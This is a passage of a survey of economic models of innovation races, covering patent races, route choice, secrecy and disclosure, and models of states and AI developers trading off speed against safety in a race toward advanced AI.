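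A company gains nothing from exploring for longer in the hope that others will follow, because one discovery shows everyone that the goal can be reached. A related model in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) assumes that the risky option produces successes at either a high or a low rate, so one success does not prove which rate applies. In that model, the presence of other players encourages experimentation, and players continue even when they are pessimistic enough that a lone player would stop.

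The result also depends on how players respond to one another. Keller and colleagues consider only strategies that depend on the current belief, so players cannot punish a rival for past shirking. Hörner and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, allow a wider range of strategies and find that players can search efficiently if their payoffs also fluctuate continuously at random.

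When players can see each other's efforts but not their results, a player may also keep experimenting to make a rival think the experiments have succeeded (*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, 2025). The player hopes that the rival will then experiment too and produce information the player can use.

Real technology races fall between the oil example and a winner-take-all contest. A follower can often still profit from a general-purpose technology, and the more it can earn, the stronger its reason to let others search first.

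### Waiting while rivals' results are pending

Developers may also hold back because a rival could already have succeeded without anyone knowing yet. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a race in which feasibility is uncertain and every experiment takes a fixed time to produce a result. Investors arrive one after another, and each decides how much to put into the search. If results were immediate, all would invest fully until their shared belief that the goal can be reached fell to a critical level, and then stop for good. With a long enough delay, investment comes in waves separated by periods with no investment.

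An investor in this model cares about the chance that the goal is feasible and that no earlier experiment has already reached it. Suppose investors put the chance of feasibility at 50%, results take five years, and the experiments under way would together succeed at a rate of 10% a year if the goal were feasible. The chance that the goal is feasible and no earlier experiment has reached it is then about 30%. If nobody starts a new experiment for five years and all the pending ones fail, the estimated chance of feasibility drops to 38%, but no earlier experiment can now win. The chance that matters to a new investor has therefore risen from 30% to 38%, even though the goal looks less likely to be feasible.

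Klein and colleagues illustrate this with the search for planets around other stars. A doctoral student choosing a topic in the early 1980s had to consider that there might be no such planets, and that another team might be about to find one. By 1992, when Didier Queloz began his doctorate, a decade of failure had made success look less likely but also discouraged many competitors. Queloz and Michel Mayor announced their discovery in 1995.

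### The value of waiting and the fear of preemption

Uncertainty about the size of the prize can delay a race even when nobody doubts that the goal can be reached. Suppose a project costs 80, and the developer will learn in a year whether the prize is worth 40 or 160, which are equally likely. Starting now gives an expected profit of 100 − 80 = 20. Waiting, and starting only if the prize is worth 160, gives 0.5 × (160 − 80) = 40, so a developer with no rivals would wait. But if a rival had more than an even chance of taking the prize during that year, waiting would be worth less than 20 and the developer would start at once.

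*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) analyses this trade-off for two firms. Real options are opportunities to invest now or later, which have a value of their own because waiting brings information. In the model, the value of the patent fluctuates, a firm cannot recover the cost of starting research, and once it starts, success comes at a constant hazard rate.

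The race can develop in two ways. In one, fear of preemption leads one firm to start early, and the other follows later. In the other, both firms hold back for longer than a lone firm would, then start together. They delay because each knows that if it moves first, its rival will have less reason to wait and will soon join in. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away and the sprint begins.

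Joint delay becomes more likely when the value of the prize is more volatile, or when the hazard rate is low, which makes a head start worth less. As the hazard rate becomes very high, the value of waiting disappears and a firm starts as soon as it expects to break even. Tan (2025) extends this approach to AGI in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and argues that waiting also loses its value if one developer's failure would be a catastrophe for all of them.

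In Weeds's joint-delay case, neither firm does any research before the race begins, but both are ready to enter, and they start at the same time. Someone who counted only active projects shortly before the race would find no competitors. The number of developers at work during a period of uncertainty can therefore be a poor guide to how many will compete when it ends.

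## Models in which developers choose among routes and decide what to reveal

In most of the models discussed so far, developers decide whether to race and how hard, but they all pursue the same approach. When several approaches might work, each developer must also choose which one to try and whether to tell its rivals what it has learned. The claim that uncertainty keeps several developers in contention depends on these choices, because if they all choose the same approach, the choice will be right or wrong for all of them.

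### One developer with several approaches

A developer that cannot tell which approach will work can try several at once. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) asked when this made sense for the US Air Force. He found the case for it clearest when the air force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which of several designs was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

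Suppose each design for a new system will cost either 100 or 200 to complete, with equal probability, and a prototype costing 10 reveals which. A developer that builds one prototype expects to spend 160 in total. If it builds prototypes of two designs and completes the cheaper one, it expects to spend 145, because both designs turn out to be expensive only a quarter of the time. A third prototype lowers the expected total to 142.5, and a fourth raises it again. If each prototype costs 40, even a second one raises the expected total. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson adds that it may sometimes be worth completing several systems and choosing between them after testing.

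Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, returned to the question and found that it pays to support more approaches when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. For example, suppose the prize is 100, each approach costs 10, and the approaches succeed or fail independently. If each has a 60% chance of success, the best number to try is two. If each has a 30% chance, the best number is four, and if the prize is also 400 rather than 100, it is seven. (With a prize of 100 and a chance below 10%, no approach is worth trying.)

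The prize for developing a general-purpose technology is so large that a rich developer has good reason to back several routes, as the Manhattan Project did with its methods of producing bomb material. But the case for parallel work is weaker if prototypes are expensive, as they are when even a first test of an approach requires an enormous computing centre.

### Why rivals crowd onto the same route

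Independent rivals divide the routes differently than a single owner would. Suppose exactly one of three routes works, with a 50% chance that it is the first, 30% the second and 20% the third. Three equally fast developers compete for a prize of 100. Each chooses one route, and a developer on the right route is sure to reach the goal.

A single owner of all three laboratories would put one on each route and be certain of success. An independent developer on the third route, however, would have an expected gain of only 20. By joining the developer on the first route, it would have an even chance of winning if that route worked, which raises its expected gain to 25. The three developers therefore settle with two on the first route, one on the second and none on the third. None of them can gain by switching routes, and the chance that anyone succeeds falls to 80%.

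When the developer on the third route abandons it, that developer gains 5 and its new rival loses 25. Their net loss of 20 is the value of the third route, which nobody now tries.

| What the developers know | Where they go | Chance that anyone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All three routes are equally likely to work | one on each route | 100% |
| The chances are 50%, 30% and 20% | two on the first, one on the second | 80% |
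| The first route fails, which leaves chances of 60% and 40% | two on the second, one on the third | 100% |
| The first route works | all three on the first | 100% |

In this example, a hint about the right route is worse than no information or full information, because it leads developers to choose the same route before anyone can be sure it works. Once they know that the first route works, all three take it and compete only on pace, each winning a third of the time. If they learn that the first route has failed, they spread out. *Innovation on Rugged Technological Landscapes* describes a similar cycle, in which firms move into niches after setbacks at the technological frontier and return when the niches become crowded.

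Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, showed that rivals also tend to choose similar projects when more than one project might succeed. In their model, two firms choose from a range of projects. The more similar their choices, the more often they succeed or fail together, and unusual projects cost more. Even if the winner receives the full value of the invention to society, the firms choose projects that are too similar. This is because a firm that chooses a more distinct project raises the chance that its rival will succeed if the firm fails, which benefits society but not the firm.

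A developer may stick with the same approach as its rival even when switching would make it more likely that someone succeeds. Suppose two developers use an approach that has a 50% chance of working for both and otherwise works for neither. If both succeed, each is equally likely to win, so each has a 25% chance of winning. If one switches to an unrelated approach with a 30% chance of working, its chance of winning falls to 22.5%, so it has no reason to switch. But switching would raise the chance that at least one developer succeeds from 50% to 65%. The developer will switch only if the other approach has more than a one-in-three chance of working.

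Dasgupta and Maskin accept that some parallel research is worthwhile, since any single project may fail, but they conclude that researchers work on projects that are "far too similar". This would help explain why several scientists often make the same discovery independently. They also found that, under fairly broad conditions, competing firms take too many risks, whereas Dasgupta and Stiglitz had found that firms might take too few. For example, if one firm's product will score between 4 and 5 for quality, a rival whose project could score anywhere from 3 to 6 may score above 5 and win the prize without adding much for society.

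Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found that firms race to make easy but less valuable inventions because a rival may make an easy invention first if they delay it. Firms may also choose difficult inventions because they can keep more of the value. To correct these choices, a government would have to account for the inventions that firms could have made instead, which patents and prizes may fail to do.

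### When rivals spread out

The 80% figure assumes that developers cannot change routes. If the two developers on the first route can recognise failure and move, one of them can try the third route later, so crowding delays success without preventing it. *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure* (Chatterjee and Evans, 2004) models two firms that repeatedly choose between two projects and see each other's past choices. If the projects differ only in their chance of being right, the firms divide their efforts efficiently. If the projects also differ in another way, such as cost, the firms may duplicate each other's work too much or too little.

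Firms can also benefit from being able to avoid searching where their rivals search. *Duplicative search* (Matros and Smirnov, 2016) models two rivals looking for treasure on an island. If they cannot avoid searching the same places, they compete away the treasure's entire value. If they have even a limited ability to avoid duplication and the island is small enough, they search all of it and both expect a profit.

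Competition after the invention can also encourage variety. Igor Letina's *The road not taken* (2013) found that, for many kinds of interchangeable products, the market supports too few different approaches. In a later version of the paper, a merger reduces both variety and duplication, while fiercer competition increases variety and reduces duplication.

The three-route example shows why fiercer competition might have this effect. Suppose two developers on a working route both finish and sell competing products. If each earns 45, each expects 22.5 from sharing the first route, more than the 20 available on the third. If a price war reduces those earnings to 30, each expects 15 from sharing, so one of them moves to the third route. A large reward for finishing second can therefore lead developers to follow the favourite route.

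A gap in ability can also lead developers to choose different routes. Suppose one of the three developers is so fast that it always wins on any route it shares. It takes the first route, so the two slower developers take the other two, one each. The developers' expected gains from a prize of 100 are then as follows.

| Developers | Before anyone knows which route works | After the first route proves to work |
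|---|---|---|
| Three equals | 25, 25 and 30 | 33 each |
| One leader and two laggards | 50 for the leader, 30 and 20 for the laggards | 100 for the leader, nothing for the laggards |

If staying in the race costs 15, all the developers stay while the right route is unknown. After the first route proves to work, the three equals still stay, but the two laggards leave. This matches the claims about contention and speed, but only because the leader is so much faster. Differences in ability do not always lead developers to try different routes. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models two firms that choose between a traditional method and an innovative one that may not work. The firms choose as a single owner of both would if they are equally good at exploiting the innovative method, but otherwise they duplicate each other's work too much.

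*Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews 2016) gives another reason why laggards try unlikely routes. In its model, firms compete to introduce successively better versions of a product. A laggard that uses the conventional method must acquire the leader's knowledge and skills, which costs more the further behind it is. An unconventional method is less likely to succeed, but its cost does not depend on the gap. Once the gap is wide enough, the laggard switches to the unconventional method, and a single success puts it ahead.

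Andrews illustrates this with high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than earlier materials. In the mid-1980s, most specialists expected the next advance to come from organic compounds. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, two researchers at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, were not experts in those compounds. Catching up with the specialists would have been hard, so they gave up relatively little by taking an unlikely route. They tried a family of oxides called perovskites and broke the temperature record by a wide margin.

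By the same reasoning, a public recipe could reduce variety by making the conventional route cheaper for laggards. In Andrews's model, a cheaper unconventional method makes a follower work harder when it is far behind, but makes both firms work less when they are close together, because falling behind is less of a setback.

### Hidden failures

Firms have little reason to publish their failures. *Rewarding Failure*, by Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki, points out that a failed project still produces useful information, because other researchers can avoid repeating it. But a firm gains when its competitors pursue a dead end. Akcigit and Liu (2013) showed in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* that rivals therefore repeat work that another firm already knows to be hopeless. Some developers that appear to be in contention may have no chance of winning on their current route.

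Secrecy about failures can also make developers give up on good routes. Suppose a route is equally likely to work or be a dead end, and that a rival has been exploring it long enough to have had a 60% chance of finding out, whichever is true. The rival has announced nothing. If rivals announced both successes and dead ends, this silence would leave the chance that the route works at 50%. If they announce only successes, the silence might mean that the rival has hit a dead end and quietly moved on. The chance that the route works then falls to

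(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

A developer that needs a 40% chance of success to justify its costs would continue if rivals announced their failures, but give up if they did not. The published version of *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (2016) includes both losses, in which firms repeat each other's dead ends and abandon the risky project early. It also considers a central arrangement that rewards firms for promptly sharing what they have learned.

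### Hidden advances

A developer may also hide a partial success. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies two firms that can develop a product with an existing method or first look for a faster one. Vaccine makers faced a similar choice during the COVID-19 pandemic between established viral-vector technology and newer mRNA technology.

Suppose that, on average, development takes five years with the existing method and one year with a faster method, which takes two and a half years to find. While neither firm has the faster method, searching for it is worthwhile because the two steps together take three and a half years. But suppose a firm learns that its rival has found the faster method and will now finish in a year on average. If discovery and development occur at constant hazard rates, the firm has about a 17% chance of winning with the existing method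 and a 14% chance if it continues to search. It therefore returns to the existing method, which Kim and Poggi call falling back.

A lagging firm that learns of the discovery but not the method therefore returns to the older route. If it also learned the faster method, it would use it and have an even chance of winning.

The discoverer could patent its method and license it to its rival, so that both could develop faster. But applying for the patent reveals the discovery, and the rival's ability to fall back improves its bargaining position. Kim and Poggi found that firms keep the method secret when the prize is very large and the law strongly protects a rival that independently found the same method. When the protection is as strong but the prize is more moderate, they patent the method and license it. Increasing the prize can therefore speed up innovation at first by making research profitable,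 but further increases can eventually slow it by encouraging secrecy. This is a reason to doubt that the enormous prize expected from a general-purpose technology will bring it sooner.

Sometimes, however, rivals are so well prepared that learning a technology is possible helps them almost as much as learning how to make it. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor which estimates that, by the end of 1947, perhaps 25 organisations could have made one just from knowing that it was possible.

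Developers may also conceal their progress. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models a race in which each firm's invention improves in random steps and the first firm to file a patent ends the race. Each firm wants to improve its invention further but fears that its rival will file first. If the firms can see each other's progress, each becomes willing to file a less valuable invention, which gives the other reason to file even sooner. If progress is private, neither knows whether its rival is close to filing, so both usually wait longer. Their fear of being beaten still grows over time, and they become willing to file less valuable inventions.

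In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, slow news about rivals helps keep a lagging firm in the race. Here, slow news gives every firm more time to improve its work, which affects both how hard firms race and how many remain.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, fitted a related model to the American seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s. It implies that the best research period for society would have been 43% longer than the one firms chose. Weakening patents until the industry supported two firms instead of four would have raised welfare by 46%, mostly because each firm would have faced fewer competitors. If the number of firms had stayed the same, the gain would have been only 5%. Hopenhayn and Squintani could not observe how quickly the seeds improved during research, so they chose values that roughly reproduced the industry's research times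 and returns. The figures are therefore more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as a measurement of its effects.

### Waiting to copy

*Experimentation, Patents, and Innovation* (Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2008) models firms that each have their own promising project and can either try it or wait. If one firm succeeds, the others can copy it.

Suppose two firms each have a different project with a 30% chance of working. A successful project earns 100 for a firm that has it alone, or 60 for each firm if the other copies it. Each firm can commit to only one project.

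| Choice | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|
| Both start at once | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Start while the other waits | 0.3 × 60 = 18 |
| Let the other start, then copy a success or try its own project after a failure | 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 100 = 39 |

Each firm would do well if both started together, but better if the other went first. When the firms follow the same strategy, each therefore starts at a random time. With these figures and a discount rate of 5% a year, the average wait before either starts is nearly 12 years, even though testing a project takes no time. The delay lowers each firm's expected gain to 18.

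Acemoglu and colleagues found that a well-designed patent system removes this delay by requiring a firm that copies an invention to pay the inventor. In the example, a fee above 30 makes copying less profitable than trying a different project, so both firms start at once. In other cases it is better for one firm to go first and the other to learn from the result, and a suitable fee can encourage that too. Research subsidies generally cannot do the same, because they do not depend on whether anyone copies the invention.

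Firms do not always wait, even without patents. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) lists several reasons for firms to do original research that others can copy. Copying takes time, so an inventor can profit from a temporary lead. A firm may also need to do its own research to understand what others publish, and talented researchers often prefer employers that let them publish. Each of these reasons makes the delay in the example less likely.

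### Whether openness tightens a race

Bostrom was writing when most leading AI companies still published much of their work, and he was mainly concerned with how publishing methods would affect the final stage of a race to superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same code, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be able to build systems nearly as good as the best.

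A close rival can make it harder for the leader to take precautions. Suppose the leader needs six months to install and test safety controls after the rest of its system is ready. It can take that time if it is two years ahead, but may lose the race by doing so if it is only a month ahead. The same applies to a safety measure that makes a system run a hundred times more slowly. A larger field also makes it more likely that at least one developer will proceed without adequate safeguards. If each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten.

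But sharing methods does not always narrow the gap between developers. Suppose one developer has four times as much computing power as its rival, and each developer's hazard rate is proportional to its computing power multiplied by the quality of its method.

| Who has a method three times as good | Richer developer's chance of winning if methods stay secret | If both have the better method |
|---|---|---|
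| The richer developer | 92% | 80% |
| The poorer developer | 57% | 80% |

Openness narrows the gap between developers if the richer one also has the better method, but widens it if a better method was keeping the poorer one close. Bostrom recognises that openness would make wealth and computing power more important, but adds that it could also help small groups. Secrecy favours large organisations because each developer must make every necessary discovery itself, whereas with open research a small group might win by adding one last idea to what everyone already knows. Whether openness lets in newcomers therefore depends on whether ideas or computing power is scarcer.

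Bostrom also gives arguments for openness. Wide access makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) notes that many people fear such a concentration of power and that AI safety researchers disagree about how open the field should be. Outside experts may also find dangers that a developer has overlooked. Bostrom thinks developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because tests give clearer feedback on capability. Sharing safety techniques seems clearly beneficial to him, as long as it does not reveal too much else.

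Timing weakens the case against openness as well. If superintelligence is still far off, methods published now would probably have spread by the final stage of the race anyway, so a developer could publish early and become secretive later. A developer that promises to share the benefits if it wins also gives its rivals less reason to hurry, but only if they believe the promise. They have little reason to believe it if the developer can stop sharing whenever it likes.

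## Models of states and AI developers racing for a dangerous technology

A firm that loses a patent race loses only what it has spent. In models of races for AI and other dangerous technologies, everyone suffers if the winner's technology fails, and going faster usually means taking fewer precautions. The uncertainty in these models can be about the racers' abilities, the role of luck or the behaviour of rivals, among other things, and each kind affects the race differently.

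### What racers know about their abilities

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much a team minds a rival's success. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

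Luck plays no part in who wins once the teams have their capabilities and have chosen their safety levels. The only uncertainty that varies is what the teams know about those capabilities. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is at its maximum. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
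| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

If two teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, neither cuts safety, because the benefit of a slightly better chance of winning would not exceed the harm from the added risk of disaster. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the runner-up, rising from almost none when the two are level to full precautions when it is a full point ahead.

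Armstrong and colleagues compare the first case to AI research, where organisations know their own resources but not how hard AI is to build or which routes lead to it. If the comparison holds, uncertainty about the route makes teams more careful. But the model represents that uncertainty only as teams not knowing a single number, and they don't choose between routes.

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners. If capabilities range from 0 to 6 and enmity is half its maximum, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. The chance is lower with five because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

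When all capabilities are public, only the strongest team can win, but the runner-up still determines how many precautions the leader takes.

### When a small lead is enough to win

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this model but let the weaker of two states win by luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

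e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2)).

The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. If m is zero, all competitors are equally likely to win. If m is very large, the competitor with the higher score almost always wins, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with searching through a wide range of ideas, and high decisiveness with improving an existing technology. Decisiveness therefore partly reflects how much is known about how to build the technology.

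The table shows what happens when both states know each other's capabilities and enmity is at its maximum. In the last three columns, one state has a lead of 0.5 in capability.

| Decisiveness | Chance of disaster if the states are level | Chance of disaster with a leader | Laggard's chance of winning | Laggard's expected gain from a prize of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 36% | 28 |
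| 5 | 60% | 47% | 31% | 9 |
| 20 | 90% | 59% | 11% | 0.6 |

As the race becomes less decisive, the winner becomes harder to predict. The laggard then has a better chance of winning, and both states race less hard.

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume there are two racers, although they note that a state might do best to stay out. If staying in the race reduced its payoff by 15, the laggard in the earlier example of a leader and a laggard would stay when decisiveness is 2 and leave when it is 5 or 20. Once the laggard left, the leader could take every precaution.

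The table also shows why news about capabilities can have opposite effects. States that learn they are evenly matched may cut safety drastically, while states that learn there is a wide gap between them may compete less. When decisiveness is as low as 2, however, evenly matched states have no reason to cut safety, and only a state that is behind does so. In the main numerical example by Emery-Xu and colleagues, making all capabilities public, rather than letting each state know only its own, raises the risk when decisiveness is above about 6 and lowers it when decisiveness is below that. States that know nobody's capability, including their own, are never more dangerous than states that know only their own.

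The American response to Soviet missile claims illustrates the danger of private information. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with one such case for each combination of a small or large gap and public or private information, which is too few cases to test it.

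### Luck or doubt about feasibility

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses almost the same formula for two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/s)),

where D is its advantage and s is what the paper calls technological uncertainty. With an advantage of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time when s is 0.1, 73% when it is 0.2 and 55% when it is 1. The paper interprets s as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, which is the basis for its finding that certainty encourages racing.

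In the formula, s measures how much luck affects which state wins, not uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The laggard's chance of winning is always 1 − P, so one of the two states is certain to build superintelligence however large s is. Raising s shifts some of the leader's chance of winning to the laggard. If there were only an even chance that superintelligence was possible, both states' chances would halve, from 88% to 44% for the first leader and from 12% to 6% for the laggard, and half the time nobody would win. The value of s is 1 divided by the decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

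Doubt about whether superintelligence is feasible would not change the states' choices in this model. If superintelligence proved impossible, racing and pausing would lead to the same result, so doubt would shrink the expected difference between them without changing which was better. It would discourage racing only if racing had drawbacks even when superintelligence was impossible, such as the money spent, and the model leaves these out.

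In the model, racing gives a state less of an advantage when luck matters more. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% risk of losing control of the technology if it wins. If two states are level and one races while the other pauses, the racing state wins 82% of the time when s, which measures the importance of luck, is 0.1, 68% when it is 0.2, and 54% when it is 1.

The next table shows how harmful a loss of control must be before a state will pause, provided its rival also pauses. A harm of 1 is equal in size to the value of winning safely, and the loser gets nothing.

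| State | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 0.8 | always pauses |
| Ahead by 0.15 | always pauses | 0.1 | always pauses |
| Behind by 0.15 | 3.2 | 1.4 | always pauses |

When luck plays a larger role in the race, laggards and states that are level become more willing to pause. But a clear leader may want the extra speed, because a slightly larger role for luck endangers a lead that was previously safe. A joint pause also needs the laggard's consent, so the overall effect in this example still favours restraint.

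A state needs a stronger reason to pause if its rival races than if its rival pauses. For evenly matched states, the harm from losing control must exceed 8.9 when s is 0.1, or 2.2 when s is 0.2, to justify pausing while the rival races. If the harm is between this threshold and the lower one that applies when the rival pauses, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

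In this model, a state that "pauses" can still win the race. One state wins even if both pause, so the choice is between fast, risky development and slower, safer development.

### Why a shared disaster may not drive racers out

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the number of firms in the model exceeds a critical level, they continue to race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

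Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 300 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 40%. Winning has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60, while losing to a rival has an expected value of −0.4 × 300 = −120. A firm would prefer that nobody reached AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be the winner. It has a reason to leave the race only if its departure would make the remaining firms slower or more careful.

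Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, an early version of the paper on preemption mentioned in connection with Weeds, starts from a similar puzzle. The theory of real options predicts delay when the outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are accelerating. In the model, a state that deploys AGI pays a cost I. The technology is safe with probability π and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. A state prefers deploying first to following once the value of AGI exceeds

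I / ((1 − 2S)π),

where S is the share of that value that goes to the follower. The cost of the disaster does not appear, because it is the same for leader and follower and cancels out.

Suppose deployment costs 10, AGI is safe with probability 80% and the follower gets nothing. A state will then deploy first once AGI is worth 12.5. But if a disaster would cost 1,000, deployment has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth more than 262.5. Between these values, each state would deploy to keep its rival from deploying first, despite expecting a loss. Doubling the cost of a disaster widens this range without changing the value at which the states deploy. If the follower received 40% of the value, the states would wait until AGI was worth 62.5. A valuable second prize therefore slows this race, as it did in several of the patent models.

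Tan's model includes a measure of how much the value of AGI fluctuates, which Tan calls technological uncertainty, but neither threshold depends on it. Tan acknowledges this and explains that the thresholds compare payoffs only at the moment of deployment. The model therefore shows that the fear of coming second can override the fear of disaster, but not how technological uncertainty affects the decision to deploy.

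*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a different conclusion about deterrence from Tan's because, in its model, a state can lower the chance of disaster by pausing. The rival may then win instead, and may do so safely. In Tan's basic model, pausing does not make the outcome safer, because the rival will deploy anyway and is just as likely to cause a disaster. Tan also considers states that each believe their own precautions are better than their rival's. A larger potential disaster then gives each state even more reason to go first.

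### How the number of developers affects their pace

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can put more into both safety and speed.

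*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each new laboratory has its own computing power instead of a share of a fixed pool. The laboratories choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The model shows how the speed of the race depends on its decisiveness and the number of laboratories.

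| Race | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories | 11% | 28 months |
| Three laboratories | 50% | 18 months |
| Four laboratories | 95% | 15 months |
| Three laboratories, half as decisive | 8% | 29 months |
| Three laboratories, twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months |

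In this model, the share of computing power a laboratory spends on research determines exactly when it reaches the technology. Chance affects only whether a catastrophe occurs and who wins the commercial prize. In the three-laboratory case, a laboratory a year ahead of both rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. Gan set the decisiveness of the race so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on research, and took the 18 months from a published scenario. The table is therefore better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

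Gan finds that if every laboratory published each finding at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. This conflicts with the claim that a public route turns a race into a speed contest. Bostrom feared that openness would tighten a race by bringing rivals closer, but in Gan's case it prevents any rival from taking a lead. The result requires continuous and immediate publication, because after the release of a single recipe, laboratories could still compete for the next discovery and keep it secret. Gan notes that delays, private research and foreign rivals would all weaken the effect.

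The two models also differ on whether one firm can slow a race by holding back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should respond to a credible commitment to caution by slowing down themselves. In Gan's model, the rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, they slow down if the commercial prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would keep without winning it, and speed up if the prize is smaller.

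### Seeing a rival stop

Developers might all want to stop but not know whether the others have stopped. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and replied "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) cite this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* as the motivation for their model of two firms.

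Each firm's technology advances at a fixed, predictable speed until the firm stops for good. Firms do not know when a disaster will strike, but they know how the risk grows as the most advanced technology improves. If neither firm has stopped yet and each can immediately see when the other stops, neither continues beyond a certain limit. A firm that stops at this limit knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

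The limit depends on how strongly a firm's profits respond to its lead. In one example by Fudenberg and Koh, where each unit of technology takes a year, the firms never continue beyond 1.0 years if a lead doesn't affect their market shares. The limit rises to 3.5 years if leads matter moderately and 4.7 years if they matter twice as much. But when leads matter that much, a firm that expects to stop first may stop well before its rival, which then also stops short of the limit. Making leads matter more can therefore cause close rivals to race for longer or one of them to leave early.

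If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues to grow. With long enough delays, both firms may race until there is a disaster, since neither gains by stopping alone. With short delays, both eventually stop, but each may wait, hoping the other stops first. On average, they race past the limit for a time roughly proportional to the delay.

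Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. In a version where the risk of disaster is constant and both firms would like to stop immediately, a race to disaster is inevitable if trust is low enough. If trust is intermediate, either an immediate stop or a race to disaster is possible. If trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop will very probably do so. Faster news that a firm has stopped does not always help, because a firm then loses less by stopping first but also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped.

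### The missing choice of route

Racers in these models decide how quickly or carefully to work, and sometimes when to stop, but not which route to try. The luck in the formula for winning only partly makes up for this omission. With an advantage of 0.2 and s at 0.1, the laggard wins 12% of the time. But in the earlier example with two possible routes, a laggard that avoids the leader's route has an even chance however far behind it is. A higher s would bring its chance close to 50%, but the model would still leave out the laggard's reason for choosing a different route and what happens if the leader has the resources to try both.

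These models also hold decisiveness constant, although Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest letting it change during a race. A public recipe would probably increase decisiveness, which means lowering s. If s fell from 1 to 0.1 while the leader's advantage stayed at 0.2, the laggard's chance of winning would fall from 45% to 12%, which supports the claim that a known route drives laggards out. But if the recipe also helped the laggard catch up, shrinking the leader's advantage to 0.05, the laggard's chance would fall only to 38%. Both racers would be close enough to gain a great deal by cutting corners.

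## Laboratory and field experiments

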